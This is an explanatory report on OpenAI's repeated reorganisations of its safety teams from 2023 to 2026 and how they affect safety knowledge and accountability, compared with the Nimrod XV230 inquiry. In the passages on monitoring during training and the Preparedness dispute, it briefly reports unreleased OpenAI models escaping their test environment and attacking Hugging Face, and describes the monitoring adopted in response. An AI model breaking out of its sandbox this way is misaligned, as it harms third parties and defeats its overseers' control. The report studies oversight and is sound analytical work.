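# How frequent restructuring affects safety knowledge and accountability inside AI developers

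## What a restructuring changes and how AI developers decide a model is safe to release

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ safety teams to find out whether a new model could do serious harm. The teams check, for example, whether a model can help a novice make a biological weapon or can break into well-defended computers on its own, and they advise on the protections it needs before release. A restructuring is a change to an organisation's units, their duties or their reporting lines. The companies often restructure their safety teams by merging them, splitting them or moving them under different managers, and they sometimes dissolve them. Restructuring a safety team can affect the company's safety knowledge, which is what it knows, written down or not, about how its systems can cause harm and how to detect and prevent it.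 It can also affect accountability, which requires an identifiable person for each danger who makes sure the company assesses and controls it and who answers for the result.

### Five kinds of change

News reports tend to treat different changes as the same. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers one such case, involving the OpenAI team that assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. One headline on Constantin's article described OpenAI as splitting it up. OpenAI disputed the report and said that the team remains. These three accounts of the same events have different implications for who now assesses those risks.

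Suppose a developer has a team of twelve, six of whom test models for biological dangers and six for hacking, under one head who reports to the chief scientist. If the company dissolves the team, its duties pass to other people or to nobody. If it splits the team, the biology testers go to one department and the hacking testers to another. Both duties survive, but nobody's job covers the two together. A merger keeps the twelve together inside a larger unit, perhaps the one that deals with everyday abuse of the company's products, where they compete with other work for money and attention. A change of reporting line can keep the same people and tests but put the team under, say, the head of product, so its warnings reach the company's leaders through different managers.

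Finally, the company may replace a team's head. This is a borderline case of restructuring because the organisation chart stays the same, but it counts because developers attach duties to posts. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), for example, the Head of Preparedness is one of a few officers who may propose changes to the rules, so a vacancy or a newcomer in that post affects more than the team below it.

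A restructuring can leave a duty without a team responsible for it, even if every employee stays. In ordinary staff turnover, such as when a tester resigns, the duty still belongs to a team and a manager knows there is a post to fill. A layoff removes many people at once, but it can also leave every unit in place. Departures and restructuring are hard to separate in practice. People may well resign because the company broke up their team, and an outsider then has trouble telling whether the resignations or the restructuring did the damage.

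### Frontier safety frameworks

A company's frontier safety framework largely determines what its safety team does and who must listen to it. The framework is a published set of rules on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it must do when a model shows them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. The tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, measure whether a model can help cause severe harm, for example through biology or hacking. A threshold is the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt.

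Frameworks differ from company to company but share some features. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the model evaluator METR, lists several, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for testing, and internal and external oversight. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

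Developers revise these documents often. Anthropic promised in its first version, from September 2023, to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, a named official for the policy. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, with sections on Risk Reports and on their review by outsiders. The rules a safety team works under may therefore change even in a year when the developer doesn't reorganize the team.

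### One model from training to release

OpenAI's procedure is the easiest to follow because the company has published who does what, and because one model, Astra, went through much of it in public in August and September 2026. The main text is the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI (2026) still described it as "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks when it added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and Europe. The company announced a rewrite of the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, but its list of safety announcements from 7 October to 9 November shows no replacement, so the 2025 text appears to have stayed in force into late 2026. Parts of the procedure depend on somebody's memory, on whoever holds a particular post, or on a test that staff can repeat in the same form, and a reorganisation can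 disrupt any of these.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability in its models: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each, it looks for a risk of "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It maintains a threat model for each, describing how such harm could happen. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, reviews and approves the threat models. Staff then develop or adopt tests based on these threat models and set in advance an "indicative threshold", a score suggesting that a model may have reached a dangerous level of ability.

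OpenAI assigns this work to "our team" without naming the team, although OpenAI (2023) had created a dedicated Preparedness team with the first version of the framework. The work depends heavily on people remembering why they considered one score alarming but not a slightly lower one. A successor who knows the threshold but not the reasons for it cannot easily tell when it is out of date.

**Monitoring during training.** The framework mostly concerns deployments, but OpenAI can also test a half-trained copy of a model if it expects severe risk before release. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while the company was testing it. OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its most capable models, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin,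 2026). Automated classifiers sample every token (a small unit of text) that the model produces and aim to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This adds about 20% to the computing required. The model that broke into Hugging Face had no such monitoring because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company underestimated what the model could do. The monitoring thus depended on a forecast of the model's abilities, and such forecasts draw on what staff remember of earlier models.

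Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers. To find the most that a determined attacker could get out of the model, testers use its strongest settings, a variant that hardly ever refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because better scaffolds may later draw out more. The procedure depends on repeating the same tests. If a new team changes the questions or the scaffold, the report's readers will struggle to tell whether a higher score reflects the model or the method.

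**Comparing the results with the thresholds.** The results go into a Capabilities Report, which the Safety Advisory Group reads. The framework has two levels: High, for models that significantly increase existing dangers, and Critical, for models that create a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. The group either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for a "deep dive", which can include attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies and outside evaluations.

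OpenAI describes using a "holistic judgment", rather than a formula, to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. This judgment also considers how sound the tests are. In its companion document, OpenAI adds that some tests can help rule a threshold out but cannot establish that a model has reached it. When OpenAI could not rule a threshold out, it has sometimes treated the model as having crossed it.

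Astra shows how such a judgment can change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out Critical abilities and was pausing work on the model. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still called the evidence preliminary. After further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra was the first model to meet the threshold. The assessment took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to "meets", and it would have been much harder if the people who made the first assessment had left or changed teams in the meantime. In its 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached this level. Instead, it applied the Critical label under the existing framework, two weeks after announcing the rewrite.

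A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. One rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI's rules require it to halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate. Staff compile a Safeguards Report, which sets out the ways the harm could happen, the protection against each, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others.

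Much of this work carries over from one model to the next. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards, and a model that could cross a threshold doesn't need a new review if an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the risk. This saves a lot of work, but someone has to know which assumptions the old report relies on. If one of them is that a model can't work unattended for days, the report may no longer apply to a model that can.

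The group's membership matters for the same reason. OpenAI's leadership appoints members for one-year terms and expects the role of chair, who makes the group's final decisions, to rotate. Leadership can reappoint members to preserve "continuity of knowledge and experience", and the company commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning. The framework therefore builds in regular turnover and offers two remedies, reappointment and record-keeping, but only record-keeping is required.

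The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, decides whether to release a model. That person can accept any remaining risk and can decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and request reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision or order a different course. This process depends on named roles, and the advisory group's influence depends on whether the decision-maker is willing to listen.

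After releasing a model, OpenAI looks for problems through automated detection, human review and investigations. Response teams look for the root cause of any incident and may write a retrospective "if needed", so recording the lessons is discretionary. At least every six months, the company decides whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It also records why it judged the risks acceptable and foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. This is a sensible way to preserve the reasoning for people who weren't involved in the decision, provided someone is responsible for checking those conditions.

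Outsiders cannot tell who that someone is. For legal compliance, OpenAI assigns responsibility to two companies, OpenAI OpCo LLC in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited in Europe. Neither framework names a risk owner for biology or for hacking, meaning one person who must ensure that the company assesses and controls that risk, and who is accountable for it. OpenAI may well have such people, but if it does, their names and duties are in internal documents, which it can change during a reorganisation without public notice.

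### Why the evidence comes from elsewhere

Studying AI developers alone cannot settle how restructuring affects safety knowledge and accountability. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and their safety frameworks go back no further than 2023, so there are few reorganisations to compare and there has been little time for the consequences to show. The companies are also secretive. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its safety work from the inside. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Government agencies have reorganised for decades and left public records of it, and investigators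 in official accident inquiries have questioned witnesses and read internal papers that no journalist would see. The comparison has limits, because agencies are not under the same pressure to release a product quickly.

AI developers borrow from older industries, including the safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for documentation of this kind before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, while conceding that it would be hard to make the argument as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Those fields also include what researchers call high-reliability organisations, such as air traffic control, which run hazardous technology with far fewer accidents than its complexity would suggest. These organisations also lose staff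 and restructure, and they have had much longer than AI developers to learn how to do so without losing safety knowledge.

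## Restructurings of safety teams at AI developers since 2023

OpenAI restructured its safety teams at least eight times between December 2023 and July 2026. The record below covers only OpenAI. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Anthropic may have reorganised theirs just as often or hardly at all.

| Date | Unit and duty | Started | Change | Where the work went | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
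| December 2023 | Trust and safety: abuse of OpenAI's products | – | OpenAI replaced the division | Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness | – |
| May 2024 | Superalignment: keeping smarter-than-human AI safe | Mid-2023 | OpenAI disbanded it | Other research teams | – |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness: advice on preparing for human-level AI | – | OpenAI disbanded it | Other departments, including the chief economist's | – |
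| Early 2025 | Preparedness: assessing catastrophic risks | December 2023 | OpenAI put all safety governance under one committee and spread the other work around | Safety Advisory Group; several teams | Rotating committee terms balance continuity with fresh views |
| Early 2026 | Mission Alignment: promoting the company's mission | September 2024 | OpenAI disbanded it | Its seven staff joined other teams | – |
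| March 2026 | All safety and security teams | – | The chief executive gave up direct oversight | – | He needed time for fundraising, supply chains and data centres |
| July 2026 | All safety teams | – | They moved under a vice president of research and safety | Same teams, new reporting line | Faster training and releases make coordination harder |
| End of July 2026 | Preparedness: assessing catastrophic risks | December 2023 | OpenAI disbanded it (Financial Times); the team remains (OpenAI) | Senior staff responsible for separate subjects | Streamlining before a stock-market listing (Financial Times) |

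A dash marks a gap in the record. OpenAI may well have given a reason in some of those cases.

### From trust and safety to Preparedness, 2023 to 2025

The first change came after Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023. *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a short news item, reports that five months later the company had given up looking for a successor and was replacing the whole division with three groups. Safety Systems would work on the safe deployment of advanced models, Superalignment on aligning AI that surpasses humans, and Preparedness on safety assessments. OpenAI had launched Superalignment in mid-2023, so at least one of the three groups already existed and "split" is not quite the right word.

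OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its computing power to its Superalignment team. The team received around 1% to 2%, on some of the company's oldest hardware, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised by Tech Brew. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders, the co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said on leaving that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in Obsolete, a freelance journalist's newsletter on the AI industry. If the computing figures are right, the team had a tenth or less of the computing power it was promised, and the date it closed is a poor guide to when OpenAI stopped doing that research at the planned scale.

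Within weeks OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, described it as a new team with the same charge as the old one. This overstates the similarity, since a committee that makes recommendations to the board cannot do the research that Superalignment did. The committee's membership also changed quickly. Besides the chief executive, Sam Altman, the original members included five senior employees: Aleksander Mądry, Lilian Weng, John Schulman, Matt Knight and Jakub Pachocki. Altman was off the committee by September 2024, when OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a board member and professor at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair it. Obsolete found that by April 2025, eleven months after the committee was announced, only Knight and Pachocki of the five employees were still in the same or similar jobs.

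Mądry set up OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023. In July 2024, OpenAI told staff that he would take on a "bigger role within the research organization", working on how models reason. A person who saw the announcement told The Information that the new role looked much less prominent than the old one. A former senior employee later told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person at OpenAI with a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all". OpenAI did not announce the change publicly. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over the team, and Tejal Patwardhan began running it day to day.

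OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended that October, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years at the company. Brundage wrote on leaving that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. He gave limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving. Some of the team's work passed to the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Fortune (2024) noted that Brundage did not say how OpenAI was reassigning the other staff. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether anyone at OpenAI remained responsible for assessing the company's readiness.

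In November 2024 Weng, the head of safety systems, left too, and Johannes Heidecke succeeded her. Early in 2025 OpenAI placed all its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group. The group's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, had worked at OpenAI for five years. A spokesperson told Obsolete that Agarwal was in charge of "all of the evaluation calls" about which protections a model needed.

Candela stopped leading Preparedness at about the same time. He announced the move on LinkedIn in April 2025, three weeks after it happened, and described himself as an "intern" on a healthcare team. The spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work, with some focusing on model capabilities, some on tests and some on protections. OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* within hours of Obsolete's request for comment. The new version described how the advisory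 group worked but did not list its members.

### Four changes in seven months

OpenAI did not fill Candela's post for most of a year. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Preparedness still had no dedicated permanent head. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman advertised the job that month at $555,000 a year plus equity, and warned applicants that it would be stressful and that they would "jump into the deep end pretty much immediately". In February 2026 he gave it to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on AI safety at Anthropic. Altman called him "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro wrote that there was a lot to do and little time to do it.

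Around the time OpenAI filled that post, it closed another team, Mission Alignment, which had existed since 25 September 2024 to promote the company's stated aim that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist", and its seven employees moved to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's duty was much broader than testing models for danger, so its closure matters less to the release process than a change to Preparedness would. It is still relevant because it moved people who had been thinking about the company's conduct as a whole.

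The next two changes affected every safety team. The Information reported that in March 2026 Altman told staff he was giving up direct oversight of safety and security to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and "building datacenters at unprecedented scale". In July the safety teams moved again, to report to Mia Glaese. She had been vice president of research and head of alignment, and became vice president of research and safety.

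Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the July move in a memo that Wired obtained. He wrote that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them faster, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a separate statement, he argued for bringing safety work into model development earlier, which is the usual argument for embedding safety staff in research. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reported both explanations. Heidecke left as the change took effect. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams under the old structure, became interim head of safety systems while the company looked for a permanent replacement. She reported to Glaese.

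Other people with long experience of OpenAI's safety work left that summer. Agarwal went in July. Achiam gave up the post of chief futurist about half a year after taking it, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left after less than a year. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) grouped these exits with those of several commercial executives before a stock-market listing. One of its sources described the wider turnover as the overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Although these departures were not themselves restructurings, Heidecke and Agarwal had run testing and governance through the earlier changes, and they left within weeks of each other, just as the reporting lines changed.

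### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face. At the end of that month, OpenAI changed its arrangements for Preparedness.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and hacking, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before its listing.

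On 18 August, an OpenAI spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson added that the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical abilities, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". Constantin added the denial to the top of the article and admitted that the outlet should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. At that point, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

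The two sides disagree about less than the headlines suggest. Both describe senior people who each answer for one subject, and Constantin treats that arrangement as undisputed. They disagree about whether those people still belong to one team. OpenAI's statement would be true if the testers still sat together, shared a budget and planned their work as one group, but also if "Preparedness" had become a name for three sets of people in different departments whose managers report to the same executive. The statement does establish that Jain is responsible for all three subjects, along with the rest of safety systems.

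The word "disbanded" is harder to apply because OpenAI said in 2025 that several teams shared its preparedness work. Eight months later it was advertising for a head of Preparedness, so either it had brought the work back together or it had kept the title after dividing the work. The July 2026 change could be a return to the structure of early 2025. Scandinaro moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself, one of the three subjects in OpenAI's statement, which named no new head of Preparedness. Whether the post still exists matters because its holder may propose changes to OpenAI's safety rules.

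Nothing public shows that the attack on Hugging Face caused the change to Preparedness, although some people have connected the two because of their timing. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* placed the decision days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, while Constantin placed it weeks after the attack itself, and they can both be right. OpenAI had already started merging safety with research by 10 July, so the change to Preparedness may have been a later step in that merger.

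OpenAI continued to apply the *Preparedness Framework* after the reported disbanding. About a week later, on 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. The company had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days and from expert assessments. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Somebody was therefore still running the tests and comparing the results with the thresholds, which is evidence that the function had not disappeared. The announcement gives no names, so it does not show whether the same people were doing the work.

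Since August, the public changes have mostly concerned oversight. In September, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the board of the nonprofit that oversees its safety practices. Christiano led alignment research at the company from 2017 to 2021 and later advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios reported in *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) that he also joined the Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter still chaired. The appointment brings back someone with first-hand knowledge of the company's early safety research, though that work predates the Preparedness team.

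The committee has used its powers. Kolter testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, cited this as limited evidence that the nonprofit was trying to do its job. The outside assessors who began work inside OpenAI in November follow a procedure that includes talking to employees, so they could in principle learn how the subject leads divide the work. No public account appears to have resolved the dispute over Preparedness.

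### How long the units and their heads lasted

The durations below are the last month minus the first, so each could be off by about a month. "Mid-2023" counts as July 2023. According to Platformer's report, Mission Alignment ended in January or February 2026.

| Unit or post | From | To | Months, by calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | May 2024 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| AGI Readiness | Unknown | October 2024 | Unknown |
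| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | January or February 2026 | 3 + 12 + 1 or 2 = 16 or 17 |
| Preparedness, if the Financial Times is right | December 2023 | July 2026 | 0 + 12 + 12 + 7 = 31 |
| Preparedness, if OpenAI is right | December 2023 | Still running in August 2026 | At least 32 |
| Head of Preparedness: Mądry | December 2023 | July 2024 | 0 + 7 = 7 |
| Head of Preparedness: Candela | July 2024 | March 2025 | 5 + 3 = 8 |
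| Head of Preparedness: no permanent head | March 2025 | February 2026 | 9 + 2 = 11 |
| Head of Preparedness: Scandinaro | February 2026 | July 2026 | 5 |
| Head of safety systems: Weng | Unknown | November 2024 | Unknown |
| Head of safety systems: Heidecke | November 2024 | July 2026 | 1 + 12 + 7 = 20 |
| Head of safety systems: Jain (interim) | July 2026 | Still in charge in August 2026 | At least 1 |
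| Chair of the board's safety committee: Kolter | September 2024 | Still in post in September 2026 | At least 3 + 12 + 9 = 24 |

Head of Preparedness is the least stable post in the table. Three people held it for a total of 20 months, an average of 6.7 months each, and it had no permanent holder for 11 of the 31 months. A head with an average tenure would be in the post for one, perhaps two, of OpenAI's six-monthly decisions on updating its safety report. Kolter has chaired the board's committee for longer than the three heads' combined tenure. The committee can ask for a delay, but it doesn't design or run the tests.

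Some of these dates are uncertain. The Information says only that Mądry set up the Preparedness team in 2023, so the team may predate the December date in Obsolete, and his tenure may have been longer. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) says Heidecke was head of safety systems for two years, while the table gives 20 months. The difference could be rounding, or he may have taken over some of the work before Weng left.

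The average lifetime of the teams is much less informative than the figures for the heads, because there are so few teams that a single disputed case changes the average by half a year. Two teams with known starting dates certainly ended, Superalignment after 10 months and Mission Alignment after about 16.5, for an average of 13 months. The average rises to 19 months if Preparedness is counted as closed after 31 months, which follows from the Financial Times's account but not from OpenAI's.

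There were eight restructurings in 31 months, about one every four months, and four of them fell in the first seven months of 2026. A tester who joined Preparedness at the start and stayed until the end of July 2026 would have worked under three heads and gone 11 months without a permanent one. The tester would also have seen four changes to the team's duties or to the managers above it, three of them in the last five months.

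### Changes that the count misses

The count is probably too low even for OpenAI, because changes that nobody leaks may never become public. The company tends to announce appointments and new bodies itself, as it did with Mission Alignment, the Safety and Security Committee and Scandinaro's appointment. Reporters or the people concerned have usually been the ones to disclose removals and closures. The Information reported Mądry's reassignment, Candela disclosed his own on LinkedIn, and Wired reported the July 2026 merger from a memo it obtained.

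Some reported changes are too poorly documented to count. Stan wrote that July 2026 was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. The first time does not obviously match anything in the table. The only earlier move of a whole safety team into research listed there, the end of Superalignment, came 26 months before July 2026. In August 2026, Axios relayed a report from Wired that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were going through a "messy" reorganisation. This may overlap with the July merger or be a separate change, and it cannot be counted without dates or the names of units. Staff could not always follow events either. A former employee told Obsolete that OpenAI kept details of its safety procedures "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or who was working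 on it.

Coverage of other developers may be thinner than coverage of OpenAI, or different, so any ranking of companies would be unreliable. A developer will look more stable than OpenAI if fewer of its former employees are willing to talk or fewer reporters cover it, whatever happens inside it. Anthropic appears in this history only because Schulman joined it from OpenAI in August 2024 and Scandinaro left it for OpenAI in February 2026. We can't infer from either move how Anthropic arranges its teams. Identifying a developer whose safety structure stayed stable would require dated evidence about its teams and their heads, not just a lack of headlines.

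The durations are also an imperfect measure of how much knowledge a company loses. A unit may continue under another name with the same people, or keep its name after losing everyone who built its tests. The person who knows the work best may also not be its official head, as Patwardhan's role under Candela illustrates. All three former heads of Preparedness moved to other jobs inside OpenAI when they gave up the post, so a successor could, at least at first, ask them why they had set a threshold where they did. Weng and Heidecke, the two heads of safety systems who left the post, also left the company.

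## How reorganisation weakened aircraft safety before the loss of Nimrod XV230

The public record of OpenAI's reorganisations is mostly dates and job titles, and it shows little about how they affected the safety of the company's models. The evidence is far better for Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, investigated for two years at the government's request and named organisational change as a significant cause in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His inquiry had no statutory powers, worked in Ministry of Defence premises and borrowed some of the ministry's staff. But he criticised senior officers by name, and Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thought the inquiry's conclusions left no doubt about its independence.

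### A fire hazard that the safety case missed

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, and XV230 had been in service since 1969. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech by Haddon-Cave (2013) to the oil and gas industry, described its last minutes. The first warnings came within 90 seconds of mid-air refuelling ending, and the aircraft exploded six minutes later. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

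Fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a duct that carried very hot air. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reprints the inquiry's executive summary, says the design flaws arose when the manufacturers fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

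The best chance to find the hazard came between 2001 and 2005, when the ministry had a safety case drawn up for the Nimrod. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases and the ministry's own Nimrod team the third, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the hot duct, and deliberately did not tell the Nimrod team how many. QinetiQ approved the work without reading BAE Systems' reports, and the Nimrod team then rated the duct's fire risk "Tolerable" on inadequate grounds. Many of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

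Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. To show that reorganisation contributed to the deaths, he therefore had to show that it made the safety case worse or kept others from noticing its faults.

### Savings and successive reorganisations

Haddon-Cave's *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* (2009), a chapter of the inquiry's report, traces the organisational causes to the Strategic Defence Review of 1998, in which the government set out to modernise the armed forces and save money. On 1 April 2000 the ministry merged the logistics organisations of the army, navy and air force into a single Defence Logistics Organisation with 43,000 staff. The merger made sense because three sets of stores and supply chains duplicated a lot of work, and Haddon-Cave accepted that reform was overdue.

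The new organisation's first chief, General Sir Sam Cowan, set a target of cutting "output costs", the cost of providing the same support, by 20% by 2005-06. He told the inquiry that he had chosen the figure himself and that "it could have been 15 per cent" or 25. He did not assess how the target as a whole might affect safety. He said that it was an aspiration, that it cut nobody's budget, and that staff would assess the risks of each change as it came up. Haddon-Cave rejected this defence because people lower down treated the target as an order, and separate assessments would not have revealed the combined effect of so many changes. The target came on top of a 3% real cut in the defence budget over three years and expected efficiency savings of 3% a year. The ministry deducted the expected savings from budgets at the start of the year, so any unit that failed to find them ran short of money.

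At the same time, the ministry moved from organising its engineers by function to organising them by project. It created about 100 Integrated Project Teams, each responsible for a type of equipment from design to disposal. The leader of an aircraft team was in charge of engineering, spare parts, staff, contracts and money. The ministry also removed layers of management above the leaders to give them more freedom. A project team has strong reasons to finish on time and within budget, so somebody outside it has to keep insisting on safety standards. Haddon-Cave argued that the new structure needed more independent checking than the old one.

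The savings soon fell behind schedule. By mid-2002 the organisation had launched over 900 cost-cutting initiatives, but by September it had achieved only 5.6 of the 20 percentage points, or 28% of the target after about 40% of the time. Cowan's successor, Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, took over that month. He was a helicopter pilot with little experience of logistics, and he admitted to the inquiry that he had "no idea" whether the target was achievable. He felt he had to "salute smartly and get on with it", and sped up the programme.

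A new change programme began in the same month, and the organisation accepted advice from the consultancy McKinsey to cut its workforce by 20% to 40%. Another programme followed in April 2004, and a further phase of restructuring in 2005. By 2006 the ministry was planning the next merger, which took effect in April 2007. The organisation's 2003 business plan listed 12 main risks, none of which concerned safety.

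### Ten weakened protections

Haddon-Cave listed ten steps that weakened the ministry's system for airworthiness (an aircraft's fitness to fly safely). Their dates matter because work on the safety case began in 2001 and was largely over by the start of 2005. Stars in the table show senior officers' ranks, from one to four.

| Protection | What happened to it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Engineer of the RAF, a three-star officer responsible for the airworthiness of every fleet | The ministry abolished the post | 2000 |
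| Full airworthiness audits, and formal reviews of each aircraft type | The reviews ended and full audits largely lapsed | 2000 to late 2005 |
| Airworthiness committee for fixed-wing aircraft, once chaired by the Chief Engineer | More junior officers took the chair | About 1999 to 2004 |
| Inspectorate that visited RAF stations to check flight safety | It became part of a joint centre that could not audit below headquarters level | April 2002 |
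| Engineers in senior posts | Three successive non-engineers managed the Nimrod team leader | 2002 to 2005 |
| Technical support for aircraft teams, including analysis of faults | The ministry merged it with support for land and sea equipment | 2004 |
| Airworthiness as a separate discipline | Managers treated it as a branch of general health and safety | Gradual |
| Role Office, which advised on engineering and analysed incidents | The RAF wound most of it down | About 2005 |
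| Two-star tier in the delegation of airworthiness | The ministry removed it | 1 April 2005 |
| Head of engineering policy | Officials proposed to abolish the post, but opponents resisted | Undated |

At least six of the ten overlapped with the work on the safety case. The proposal to abolish the engineering policy post shows which way opinion was moving in the ministry, but it can't have weakened supervision while its opponents were still blocking it.

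In the 1990s the Chief Engineer chaired the formal reviews in person. The officers in charge of each aircraft type had to justify its airworthiness to him, and one former official recalled that "you would get skinned alive" for not knowing the state of your fleet. Five officers worked permanently on audits, examining actual decisions as well as procedures. The RAF also required that if a non-engineer filled a post in the management chain, engineers fill the posts directly above and below it.

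The Ministry of Defence delegated responsibility for airworthiness through personal letters. The defence secretary gave authority to the Chief of Defence Logistics, who passed it to a two-star director, who passed it to the leader of each aircraft team. Each officer who delegated authority still had a duty to make sure the recipient was doing the job. When the ministry removed the two-star tier from this chain, team leaders received their letters directly from a four-star officer. An officer of that rank had too many other duties to supervise them closely, might know little about aircraft engineering, and was hard for a team leader to approach. The two-star officers continued to make decisions about the teams' business but were no longer responsible for how those decisions affected airworthiness. The Nimrod team leader, Group Captain George Baber, told the inquiry that he had felt "abandoned".

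This change came too late to explain the faults in the safety case. It may have made people less likely to discover them in the 17 months before the fire, but supervision was already poor. The two-star director oversaw about 25 teams and had many other duties. The managers between him and Baber were a navigator, a supply officer and a pilot, and Baber did not report directly to an engineer until 2005. Baber's letter of delegation, dated November 2003, heavily emphasised the change programme and dealt with airworthiness in the last of its 31 paragraphs.

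Baber also held two roles with competing demands. As team leader he had to deliver on time and within budget, and as the team's Project Engineer he had to uphold safety and good engineering practice. The ministry let team leaders who were qualified engineers choose whether to hold both roles. In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, which raises a similar concern, although that post is several levels higher and has separate safety managers below it.

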